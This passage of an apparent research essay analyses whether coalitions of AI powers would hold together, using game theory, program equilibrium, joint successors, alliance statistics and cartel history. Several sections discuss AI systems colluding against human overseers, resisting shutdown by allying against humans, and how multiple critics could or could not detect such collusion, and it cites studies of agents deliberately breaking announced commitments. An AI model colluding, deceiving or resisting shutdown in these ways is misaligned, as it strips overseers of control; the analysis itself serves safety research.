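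The pattern also depends on tiny differences in power. If the players were exactly equal, neither member of a pair could overcome the other, and the safe sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With powers of 4, 3 and 3, the two weaker players could safely destroy the leader, but if one of them had 3.1 instead, the player with 3 would then lose to its partner. A difference that small would be unlikely to decide a real war between AI systems.

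The incentives change when luck affects who wins a fight. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, the player with 4 gets a third of the prize by staying. If it instead helps the player with 5 destroy the weakest player, which is certain to succeed, and then fights its partner, its chance of winning is 4/9, in proportion to their strengths. That gamble is worth about 0.44 of the prize, so a player that cares only about its average gain would accept it unless its losses from fighting exceeded 0.11 of the prize. If the first attack were also a gamble, which the pair would win 9 times out of 12, the player's overall chance would be 9/12 × 4/9, or one-third. This equals its share from staying, so it would stay if fighting caused it any loss.

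Fear of later betrayal restrains a system most when wars are destructive, or when a slightly weaker system is almost certain to lose. It does little to restrain a system that needs more than its present share to get anything it values, and would gladly risk that share for a chance at everything.

### How a threatened power can buy safety

A threatened player in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues cannot give away any of its power. Political scientists who modeled the balance of power in the 1980s let players do so. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that national leaders want more resources but also want to ensure their countries' survival. Resources in this kind of model measure both wealth and strength, and a power with more than half of the total can overcome all the others combined.

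Suppose that the powers with 4 and 5 threaten to divide up the power with 3. The total is 12, so half is 6. The threatened power can give 1 unit to the power with 5, with this result:

| | Threatened power | Second power | Third power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| After the transfer | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The third power now has exactly half of the units and cannot lose to the other two. It cannot safely take more, because the other two hold the rest and will resist together, since if either fell, the other would be next. The third power has the most it could get without a war, so it has no reason to continue the attack. The threatened power has lost 1 unit instead of all 3.

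The gift must bring the recipient to exactly half of the total resources. A larger gift would make the recipient the single dominant system, and a smaller one would leave it with something to gain by attacking. Giving to the second power would also work, but it would take 2 units instead of 1.

This protection extends to every power that could turn some losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call such a power essential in their 1989 book on the balance of power. All three powers in the example are essential. In a world with powers of 5, 4, 4 and 1, a coalition needs more than 7 of the total 14 to win. Any two of the larger powers can win together, and adding the smallest never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. Even if the smallest gave everything it had to the strongest power, that power would have only 6, less than half the total. The smallest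 power is therefore inessential, and the model gives it no protection.

Small size alone doesn't make a power inessential, though. If four participants have powers of 7, 4, 2 and 1, the leader has exactly half the total. Any one partner would give it a majority, and it takes all three of the others to match it, so the weakest of the three matters as much as either of the other two. A weak participant, human or AI, might therefore be safer next to a system with exactly half the world's power than among several smaller rivals.

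Ordeshook and colleagues distinguish system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. The transfer from 3 to 5 preserves every state but changes the distribution. It doesn't require a lasting alliance, since the partnership between the two attackers ends when one of them accepts the gift.

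*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner 1986) uses models that do not allow gifts. States take turns choosing whom to attack, attackers absorb a victim's resources gradually, and changing targets takes time. Suppose again that the powers with 4 and 5 attack the power with 3, and that the victim directs all its resistance at the power with 4. The power with 5 then absorbs the victim's resources unopposed. As it approaches half of the total, the power with 4 has to stop attacking the victim and join it against the power with 5, which would otherwise overcome them both.

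The victim loses part of its resources but survives. Wagner concludes more generally that victims can keep their independence because states cannot stop their allies from profiting unequally from a conquest. The attackers' distrust of each other protects the victim, even though neither wants to protect it. This distrust gives a third party a selfish reason to act against an aggressor, which was missing from the two-player game.

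Political scientists disagreed about whether a gift would replace this fighting. Powell and Niou each pointed out to Wagner that the victim would lose less if it immediately gave the unopposed attacker enough to reach half the total resources. Wagner replied that this works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete. Otherwise, that attacker can make a counteroffer, and it and the victim will both prefer to join forces against the recipient. AI systems could transfer money or access to computing power almost instantly, which makes the gift more likely to work, but factories or guarded data centres would take longer to transfer.

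Wagner found that worlds with two to five powers can be stable when one power's gain is always another's loss, and that conflict of interest promotes stability. In one well-defined sense, the most stable number is three. He also found that some distributions of power lead to both stability and peace, and that the more stable of these are unequal. If these results carry over to AI, completely opposed goals would not by themselves make a world of many AI systems unstable.

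### What the models assume

The models differ in what they assume about information, the division of resources and the cost of war.

| Model | Information | Resources | Cost of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-or-wait table | Both know the payoffs but choose without seeing the other's choice | No bargaining over shares | Mutual attack cuts each side's chance from 50 to 20 |
| Powell | Complete, with nothing hidden | Divisible in any proportion in the basic model | War destroys part of what is in dispute |
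| Acemoglu and colleagues | Everyone knows everyone's power | Power determines each survivor's share, and nobody can transfer power | Little or none |
| Wagner | Each state sees all earlier moves | Attackers can take any amount, but gradually | None when one side's gain equals the other's loss |
| Niou and Ordeshook | Everyone knows everyone's resources | Infinitely divisible and transferable | None in the basic model |

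Ordeshook and colleagues later added economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography to the balance-of-power theory. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook concluded only that there is at least one world in which a balance of power ensures every state's survival, and they compared that world to the frictionless planes of physics.

The assumption that everyone can measure power exactly may be the most dangerous one to get wrong. If the threatened power in the example mistakenly gives away 1.1 units instead of 1, the recipient has 6.1 of the 12 units and can overcome everyone. AI systems' strength would depend on skills, secret plans and undiscovered weaknesses as well as computing power, so a threatened system might not know it had given the recipient more than half until after the transfer.

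Resources might also not behave as the models require. A system that gives up a data centre loses it, but a threatened system could share an algorithm, such as a better hacking method, and keep using it. The recipient would become stronger without the giver becoming weaker, so neither could work out the right gift by dividing a fixed total.

Growth brings back the commitment problem. Suppose three players have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and everyone knows that the strongest will soon have 8, more than the other two combined. Those two could eliminate it today, by 7 to 5. If they cannot take its power, the player with 3 has no reason to help, because its partner would eliminate it next. If they can, the player with 3 could take 3 units and the player with 4 could take 2, leaving them with 6 each and neither able to overcome the other. But the stronger partner would have to let the weaker one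 take the larger share, and could do better by breaking that promise halfway through the division.

A binding agreement would solve the problem for those two partners, but Wagner concluded that improving states' ability to make binding agreements may reduce the stability of the whole system. In the original trio, the player with 3 survives because the other two cannot trust each other to divide its resources safely. If the players with 4 and 5 could bind themselves to finish with 6 each, they could destroy it without fearing each other.

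## What binding agreements between AI systems would change

Allies betray each other in these models mostly because nothing holds them to their promises. AI systems may not have this problem, because they might be able to read each other's code, prove how they will act, or build a joint successor that serves them both. This is the most serious objection to the claim that AI coalitions are unstable.

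### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code, then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

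The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. A player that submits anything else against it gets at most 1 point, because the program defects. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program to several earlier works, the first from 1984.

The program is fragile, though. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Separately built AI systems would never pass a test that requires identical code.

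*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version that searches only for proofs up to a set length. If its proof system proves only true statements, this version cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can exploit it.

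Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each one's behaviour depends on finding a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. That much can be proved from the code alone, so Löb's theorem guarantees the proof that both programs are looking for. Critch extended the reasoning to programs with limited resources, which cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

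A program could also run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if each program always ran the other, the simulations would never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 10%, a chain between two players is ten programs long on average. With three players, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the tenth level has an average of more than 350 simulations. Coalitions need at least three players, so the programs would need an additional mechanism, such as shared random numbers.

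In the earlier attack-or-wait table, a system could run a program that waits only if it can prove that its partner will wait. If the partner planned to attack, the system would attack too, and the partner's chance of control would be 20% instead of 51%. Binding code could also solve the commitment problem between a rising system and a declining one by making the later transfer of resources automatic, but only if the rising system cannot rewrite the code. An AI system that can retrain itself might be able to change its program after the other side has read it, which Tennenholtz's players cannot do.

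Program equilibrium makes cooperation possible but not certain. Duclaux and colleagues note that two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. They also studied programs with only partial information about each other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last and the amount that emerged when higher-scoring programs became more common. The researchers regard this as a warning, because the cooperation in their model represents AI systems colluding against the people who oversee them.

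### Building a joint successor

Dai used "merging" to mean that two AIs would build a third one, which would try to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores for how much each values an outcome). The two AIs would then transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

Suppose two systems have chances of 0.6 and 0.4 of winning a war against each other, and the war would destroy a fifth of everything. Their expected shares from fighting are 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, and 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. A joint successor that divides everything 60:40 between their goals gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Both do better because nothing is destroyed. Both would also prefer any division that gives the first system between 0.48 and 0.68 to war.

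A weighted average of two goals does not necessarily divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose the paperclip and pencil makers merge, and each unit of matter can make one paperclip or one pencil. A successor that maximises 0.6 times paperclips plus 0.4 times pencils will never make a pencil, because a paperclip adds 0.6 to its score and a pencil adds only 0.4, so the pencil maker would be better off fighting. The two systems could avoid this by giving each goal a fixed share of the matter, or by drawing lots at 60:40 odds. A weighted average does produce a split if each system values additional matter less as it gets more. If the value of a share is its square root, weights of about 0.55 and 0.45 produce a 60:40 split.

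Dai thought it would be much easier to verify a new AI while building it than to prove what code an existing AI is running. Two AI systems could build a joint successor at a site they both monitor and gradually hand over their assets to it. Suppose they have strengths of 6 and 4, and each hands over a tenth of its original strength at every step. After five steps, they have 3 and 2, and the successor has 5. If the stronger system then cheats, it has 3 against the other two's combined 7. Even after one step, it would have 5.4 against 4.6, compared with 6 against 4 at the start. If the chance of winning rises with relative strength, it would therefore have done better to fight at the start than to cheat later.

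Other minds might not be able to merge, but Dai suggested that they could modify themselves to share one combined goal if a trusted third party checked and enforced the change. He noted that this process might stop when only two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

### Checking what a system really runs

A system could show its partner a cooperative program and run a different one. It could also keep a hidden copy of itself, with its old goals and some computing power, while its partner inspects the joint successor. Even honest disclosure might not be enough, because the behaviour of current AI systems depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to derive a general proof of future behaviour from them.

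*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to enforce a contract without inspecting the agent itself. The agent works inside an "Airlock", a sealed software environment that is its only channel to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. Before the agent starts work, both parties confirm that the Airlock is the one they agreed on by using remote attestation, in which hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running.

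In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent under a contract that limits spending to 2,000 euros and requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The hotel then gets a 5, which is still too low. The check works without anyone detecting the agent's motive.

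Ciliberto and colleagues developed the method for one agent under one contract. The parties must be able to write down what they want in a formal language, and they still have to trust the proof checker and the models of what each tool does. Rival AI powers would face a harder problem, since an Airlock controls only what the parties put inside it. To enforce a promise not to attack, they would have to put every weapon, data centre and copy of each system inside one, because any copy left outside could still attack.

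Current language-model agents do not reliably keep promises without enforcement. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six repeated games in which agents recorded a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Agents that broke their announcements had usually planned to do so, and where deception was most common, more than 90% of the broken announcements were planned. The same model always kept its word in one game and almost always broke it in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which created gaps in their scores from the first round to the last.

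*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that structured protocols reliably raised the success rate of negotiations to 100%. But in an auction designed so that honest bidding is the best strategy, one model behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts and another hardly did. A proof that cooperation is an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that a particular AI system will cooperate.

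Language-model agents can already use simple forms of the tools that binding agreements would require. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents wrote programs that read each other's code and adapted to it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) found that agents that negotiated and carried out their own contracts performed poorly in asymmetric settings. This weakness matters because allied AI powers would rarely be exactly equal.

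### Racing to commit first

Binding commitments also create a new way for bargaining to fail. In the merger example, war is worth 0.48 to the first system and 0.32 to the second. If the first system visibly commits to fight unless it gets 0.67, the second does better to accept 0.33 than to fight. But if the second commits first to fight unless it gets 0.51, the first does better to accept 0.49. If both make these commitments before seeing the other's, they fight, because the two demands add up to more than 1.

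Each system therefore wants to commit first, a situation known as a commitment race. If both commit before either sees the other's demand, the demands total 1.18 and they fight, although both would have preferred a 60:40 split. Mutual inspection may not prevent this. A threat works only if its target knows about it, so a system might avoid reading its rival's code until it has committed itself.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points to a possible remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, which is a restriction on commitments that is guaranteed not to harm any party. For example, the two systems might agree to settle clashing demands by drawing lots instead of going to war, with each system's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning the war. Both would gain, as long as neither made bolder demands because a clash had become less destructive.

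### Compatible systems or one joint system

Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argued for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, that even superintelligent systems might fail to reach an agreement that both prefer to conflict. One reason is that there are many such agreements and no uniquely correct way to choose among them. In the merger example, the two systems could apply at least three reasonable rules:

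| Rule | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Divide everything in proportion to the chances of winning a war | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Give each its value from war, plus half of what war would destroy | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Divide everything equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three rules leave both systems better off than war would. But if the first system refuses anything below 0.60 and the second refuses anything below 0.42, their demands exceed the total by 0.02, and they will fight. A system might refuse a profitable offer because it has committed to its standard of fairness so that others can't exploit it. It could have acquired that commitment in training, by imitating people, or from developers in a commitment race.

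Torges's other reason is that systems may start with different beliefs about each other's private information. One system might think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. More intelligence would not necessarily remove the disagreement, because several starting beliefs can be reasonable, and which one a system holds may depend on accidents of its training.

He compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48% of the money, but in fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. People brought up differently seem to learn different ideas of a fair offer, and separately trained AI systems might too. The comparison is only suggestive, and it is weaker for language models because they learn from much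 of the same text.

The systems could try to agree on a bargaining rule first, but each rule favours one of them, so they would face the same problem again. Torges thinks that developers may be better placed to solve it, because they don't yet know which rule would favour them. He describes two options:

- Developers could build separate but compatible systems, for example by coordinating on how they train them or by having them interact before release.
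- Developers could build one joint system, so that there are no separate AI systems to bargain with each other.

Torges prefers a joint system on altruistic grounds, partly because its developers would find it harder to back out. But they would have to agree on what it should do and set up an organisation to run it. He thinks these difficulties favour compatible systems, and he knows of no case where rivals merged their projects to solve a coordination problem of this kind. He still expects a joint system would appeal to a small number of private developers who understood the stakes.

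In his model, agreements on compatible systems largely enforce themselves, because neither side gains by departing from a shared rule. This holds for choosing a bargaining rule, but not when one system can profit from a surprise attack.

### Three parties with enforceable contracts

A third party makes even well-enforced agreements harder to reach. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the arrangement with the greatest total value. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged this in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981) with an example of two polluting firms, A and B, and a laundry, C. Total profits are highest if C pays A and B to close.

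| Firms acting together | Joint profit |
|---|---|
| A alone | $3,000 |
| B alone | $8,000 |
| C alone | $24,000 |
| A and B | $15,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 |
| All three | $40,000 |

The core is empty, as in the majority game, because the three firms would need $41,000 to stop every pair from leaving and have only $40,000. Suppose A gets $4,750, B gets $9,750 and C gets $25,500. B and C together get $35,250 but could get $36,000 on their own. If they leave, A can then tempt one of them away. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would keep making new contracts forever.

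Coase, in a comment of the same year under the same title, accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion. He calculated that if pairs of firms kept replacing each other's deals and split the gains equally, A, B and C would earn on average about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, less than each would have earned by staying with the original deal. He also objected that these contracts could be broken at will. A binding contract could remove any gain from leaving by making A or B pay $10,000 per period for reopening the deal, and making C pay $20,000 to whichever firm it excluded by dealing with the other.

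Penalties protect a contract only after all three firms have signed it. B and C could first sign their own binding contract, then offer to buy out A. The buyout would add only $1,000 to total profits, so A would end up with at most $4,000 instead of $4,750. Binding contracts can stop the endless bargaining, but they also reward the pair that signs first.

Robson (2012), in *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining*, showed that three-party bargaining of this kind is equivalent to a majority game whose players may differ, so the Coase theorem fails exactly when that game's core is empty. Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, argued that Coase's intuition may still hold if the parties care about their reputations. Concern for reputation could restrain AI systems that expect to bargain with many others, but it would matter much less to a pair about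 to take control of everything.

Three AI systems that can merge face a similar problem. Suppose everything they are competing for is worth 1, any two are certain to defeat the third, and war destroys a fifth of the total. Each pair can then get 0.8 by merging and attacking, so a merger of all three would need to be worth 1.2 to be safe from every pair, but it is worth only 1. A merger that gives all three equal shares is safe only if war destroys at least a third of the total. If war is less destructive, each system has a reason to join a merger of two before the others do.

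Merging would also remove the distrust that protected the earlier trio with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Any merged pair has at least 7 of the 12 units of strength and becomes a single dominant system. This lasting alliance ends the multipolar world, and there is peace only if the third system surrenders.

### Whether many AI systems would collude

If AI systems can make agreements like these, they might use them against their human overseers. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to do so, but the engineer Eric Drexler disagrees. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that people can arrange many AI systems so that collusion is a losing strategy, even if none of the systems is trustworthy.

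Drexler argues that collusion is harder when many different systems have conflicting roles and communicate little, and when one defector can expose the plan. Developers already have practical reasons to create these conditions. They can have several systems compete to propose answers and others compete to find faults, and they can use fixed models that answer each question without remembering the last. If twenty critics each have an independent 10% chance of reporting a deception, the chance that nobody reports it is about 12%. If the critics are copies that all make the same choice, that chance is 90%.

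A few developers make the leading AI models, and most of the systems in use are copies of those models. The models also learn from much of the same text, and many of them will communicate over the open internet. Developers could count all copies of a model as one critic, but they might then have only a handful of independent critics.

Critics also point out that AI systems don't need similar goals to want to collude. Suppose humans may shut down two systems with unrelated goals. Both systems would prefer to defeat the humans and toss a coin for control, since an even chance of control is better than none. But either system could side with the humans against the other, and the coin toss works only if the loser accepts the result. If AI systems can verify each other's promises but not those of humans, they have a reason to choose each other as partners.

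Adding more systems doesn't always help either. Authoritarian rulers often keep their inner circles small, because a larger circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough supporters for a coup. Each new member makes a plan riskier if a single report would ruin it, but may make the plan easier if it needs only some of the members.

Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. But his argument concerns systems that answer questions in a setting where people control the choice of critics and the channels of communication. It applies much less to independent AI powers that can choose their own partners and communicate in private.

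## How often allied states and cartel members defect

States cannot bind themselves to agreements as tightly as AI systems perhaps could. No court can make a great power fight for an ally, and a government cannot prove to its partners what it will do in five years. The history of alliances therefore shows how often states keep their promises when they have little reason to beyond self-interest and reputation.

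Political scientists measure how often allies defect by checking what a state's allies did when it was at war. Their estimates of the share of cases in which allies honored their commitments range from about a quarter to about three-quarters.

### Alliances tested by war

In 1980, the political scientist Alan Ned Sabrosky published one of the lowest figures for how often allies fought alongside a partner at war, 27% for the years 1816 to 1965. The Strategist's *Do alliances work?* (2012) reports that, in the rest of his cases, the ally stayed out (61%) or fought on the other side (12%).

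Sabrosky counted every war, including those the ally had not promised to join. He also included agreements only to consult or not to attack each other. A state could therefore keep its promises and still lower the figure.

In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell counted only cases in which a war triggered the treaty's terms. An ally kept its promise if it did what the treaty required, whether that was fighting alongside its partner or staying neutral. States kept their promises in 74.5% of these cases. Leeds found a rate of about 75% in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), using detailed treaty data for 1816 to 1944.

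The Southeast Asia Collective Defence Treaty shows why the terms matter. The United States had limited its obligation under the treaty to communist aggression, so the treaty did not require it to help Pakistan when India attacked in 1971, though a separate agreement with Pakistan did. Sabrosky's 27% is the better guide to whether an ally will help in any war at all, and the 74.5% is the better guide to whether it will do what it agreed to do.

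The higher figure fell when researchers added recent wars. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach for 1816 to 2003 and found that states fulfilled only 50% of their commitments, and 41% of their promises to defend an ally. Based on the data in *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, allies kept about 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945, or 61%, but only 6 of 43 from 1945 on, or 14%.

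Storm doubts that allies really became so unreliable. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count a state as having joined a war only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 people in battle. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States sent missiles and artillery, escorted supply ships and prepared for possible nuclear strikes. Taiwan kept the islands, but the data list the American commitment as violated.

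Large alliances are also at a disadvantage because one absent member can make the whole alliance count as having failed. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann recorded the pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States as violated in the Korean War because their source listed New Zealand as absent. A later version of that source lists New Zealand as a participant, which would reverse the verdict. If each ally independently has a 90% chance of helping, the chance that all of them help is 59% with five allies and 12% with twenty.

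In the newest estimate, which falls between the extremes, states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that war invoked over two centuries (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, 2025). The paper also finds lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with many members, but attributes this to a few closely related cases. The Arab League shows how such repetition can affect a total, since it appears seven times in the list that Storm reproduces, always as violated.

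| Study | Period | What counts as keeping faith | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Fighting on the ally's side, whatever the treaty required | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required | About 75% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required, with a minimum of troops or deaths for joining a war | 50% |
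| Chiba and colleagues | Two centuries | Fulfilling an alliance that war invoked, under several definitions | About two-thirds |

The argument for rapid breakdown predicts that allies will attack each other after a joint victory, but none of these figures measures how often that happens. The 12% who fought on the other side come closest, though Sabrosky's wider definition of an alliance makes even that figure hard to interpret. Most states that let an ally down do so by staying out of the war.

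### Which alliances war tests

A state that expects its target's allies to fight has a good reason not to attack, so the most reliable alliances may never appear in the data. Suppose 80 of 100 alliances would always hold and 20 would always fail. If attackers challenge 4 of the reliable alliances and 8 of the unreliable ones, researchers would observe 12 tests and 4 kept promises. They would report that allies keep their promises 33% of the time, although 80% of the alliances were reliable.

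This problem is probably worse for recent decades. Storm calculates that war tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. The data include no tests of NATO. Its members invoked their defence clause after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but the data exclude that case because the attacker was not a state.

Another kind of selection pushes the rate up. Alliances are hard to form, and leaders mostly sign treaties they expect to keep, so the figures leave out the promises that states considered and decided not to make. A rate of 75% among partners who chose each other carefully is weak evidence about how systems pushed together by a sudden common threat would behave. AI systems that allied in a hurry might resemble the states that never signed more closely.

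Nobody knows the combined effect of these two biases, so it is unwise to use any of the rates to forecast defection in AI coalitions. The conditions under which states break their promises are more useful.

### When states break their treaties

Leeds expected some states to break treaties because circumstances had changed since they signed, and others because they would face few consequences. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* supports both expectations. Changes in a state's power, or in how it makes policy, strongly predict that it will fail to honour an alliance. Major powers and non-democratic states, which Leeds argued face fewer consequences for breaking their word, also violate treaties more often.

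The effect of changing power fits Powell's model of the commitment problem. A state may no longer need its partner once it has grown stronger, or may be unable to provide the promised help once it has grown weaker. The finding about major powers is worrying for weaker members of a coalition, because the partner they need most may have the least to lose by leaving.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examines two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. Non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a different part of society came to support their leadership. Such a change had no effect in democracies, possibly because democratic institutions make it harder for a new leader to abandon old commitments.

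Nieman and Gibler argue that an alliance's reliability depends on its members' strategic surroundings and opportunities to renege, not on whether they are democracies. If they are right, a democracy in a safe region may look loyal largely because nothing tempts it to leave. The same doubt would apply to an AI system that had always cooperated but had never received a good offer from a rival.

Many alliances end without anybody breaking them, so one that lasts only a few years has not necessarily suffered a defection. About a third end because a member violates them, and a quarter end because the members agree to replace them with a new treaty. Another 16% expire once they have served their purpose, and 11% end because an outside power conquers a member.

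### The Balkan League

The Balkan League of 1912–13 fits the pessimistic argument about AI coalitions unusually well. Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro all wanted Ottoman territory in Europe, and none could take it alone. Together they defeated the empire within months, then fought each other over the territory they had won.

Serbia and Bulgaria had foreseen the danger, so when they allied in March 1912, they secretly agreed how to divide Macedonia, the region both wanted most. Bulgaria would get the larger part, and the Russian tsar would decide who got a disputed zone in the north-west. Bulgaria's treaty with Greece, signed that May, did not divide the territory, perhaps because trying to would have prevented the alliance.

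The war changed both the size of the gains and who held them. Austria-Hungary insisted on an independent Albania, which deprived Serbia of the Adriatic coast it had expected to keep. Serbia then demanded more of Macedonia, including land it had promised to Bulgaria. It argued that it had helped Bulgaria besiege Adrianople with troops the treaty did not require, and that Bulgaria had not sent the troops it had promised for Macedonia. Bulgaria had done much of the hardest fighting, but mostly further east, in Thrace, so Serbian and Greek soldiers occupied most of the disputed land.

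The Ottomans signed a peace treaty on 30 May 1913. Two days later, Serbia and Greece allied against Bulgaria. Bulgaria could negotiate from a weak position, accept the tsar's arbitration and hope that Serbia would obey, or attack. Its soldiers had been away from home for more than eight months and wanted to leave, so waiting would have weakened its position further. It attacked both former allies on the night of 29 June, about fifteen months after the first treaty of the Balkan League.

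The attack was a disaster for Bulgaria. Romania invaded from the north, and the Ottomans retook Adrianople. Bulgaria lost most of what it had hoped to gain in Macedonia, and some of its own territory to Romania.

Game theory describes much of this well. Once the common enemy had lost, two of the allies could do better by combining against the third, as in the majority game. Bulgaria's position was also getting worse with time, which gave it a reason to strike early. But every member of the League survived and no single power came to dominate, because when Bulgaria tried to take more by force, others joined in to stop it or profit from its weakness.

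The League also shows the limits of planning for disputes in advance. *Allying for Peace*, by Long, Nordstrom and Baek, argues that some treaty provisions can signal a commitment to peace between allies and create ways to settle their disputes. Serbia and Bulgaria had such a provision, arbitration by the tsar, but it failed because Serbia wanted to reopen the basic division and neither side was sure the other would accept an unfavourable ruling.

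### NATO after the Soviet Union

NATO had 16 members when its main enemy, the Soviet Union, broke up in December 1991. By 2024 the alliance had 32.

Waltz predicted in 1993 that NATO would gradually disappear, since states ally against threats and the threat had gone. In his 2000 article, he attributed its survival mainly to the United States, which was strong enough to keep the organisation going and found it useful for influencing Europe. The political scientist Celeste Wallander offered a different explanation the same year, in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*. She argued that members could use NATO's shared procedures, planning and joint command for other purposes, so keeping it was easier than starting again. Members had already used them this way in the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo.

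A simpler difference between NATO and the Balkan League is that the League's members wanted the same land, while NATO's members had none to divide. They had not conquered the Soviet Union, and none of them had joined in the hope of taking its territory. They mostly wanted security from NATO, and one member's security did not reduce another's.

The balance of power inside NATO was also different, because no plausible group of members could have overcome the United States, and the United States had little to gain by attacking any of them. But a dominant member and a joint command are not enough to preserve an alliance. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had both and dissolved in 1991. The Soviet Union had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep them under its control, and once it stopped using force, its allies wanted to leave.

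Two or three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. If the division of gains mattered most, the paperclip and pencil makers resemble the Balkan League, and AI systems that mainly want protection from shutdown are more like NATO. But protection might not satisfy those systems for long if they also have unlimited goals.

### How long cartels last

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or output low. Each firm can gain by secretly selling more than its share. Where cartels are illegal, members cannot ask a court to enforce their agreement and must hide it from the authorities. In that respect, cartels are a better comparison than states for AI systems that collude against their overseers.

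The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed a large body of research on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but this is a poor guide to how long any one cartel will last, because durations varied widely. Many cartels broke up within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and some survived for decades.

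Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating broke up cartels only occasionally, less often than the prisoner's dilemma might suggest. The greater problems were new firms entering the market and members failing to adjust their agreement when conditions changed. Price wars that look like punishment for cheating were often bargaining over new shares.

Successful cartels monitored their members closely. Some had a trade association collect each member's sales figures, while others hired outside auditors or sold everything through a joint agency. Cheating is more attractive when it takes longer to detect. In the earlier points-based dilemma, the other player notices cheating after one round, so cooperating scores at least as well as cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50%. If detection takes twelve rounds, and the cheater gains 2 points in each, that chance must be at least 94%.

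Punishment worked less well than monitoring. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow studied international cartels that American or European authorities had caught, and separated those ended by legal action from those that collapsed on their own. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, while those with a plan for compensating members when sales shifted were less likely to. Under the citric acid cartel's plan in the 1990s, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less than its own. Retaliation may partly reflect cheating that was already weakening the cartel.

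These studies cannot show how often the law ends cartels in general, because researchers know little about cartels that nobody caught. Legal action inevitably accounts for a large share of endings in a sample of convicted firms. The long-lived cartels in such samples still show that firms with opposed interests and no enforceable contract can cooperate for many years.

### States, firms and AI systems

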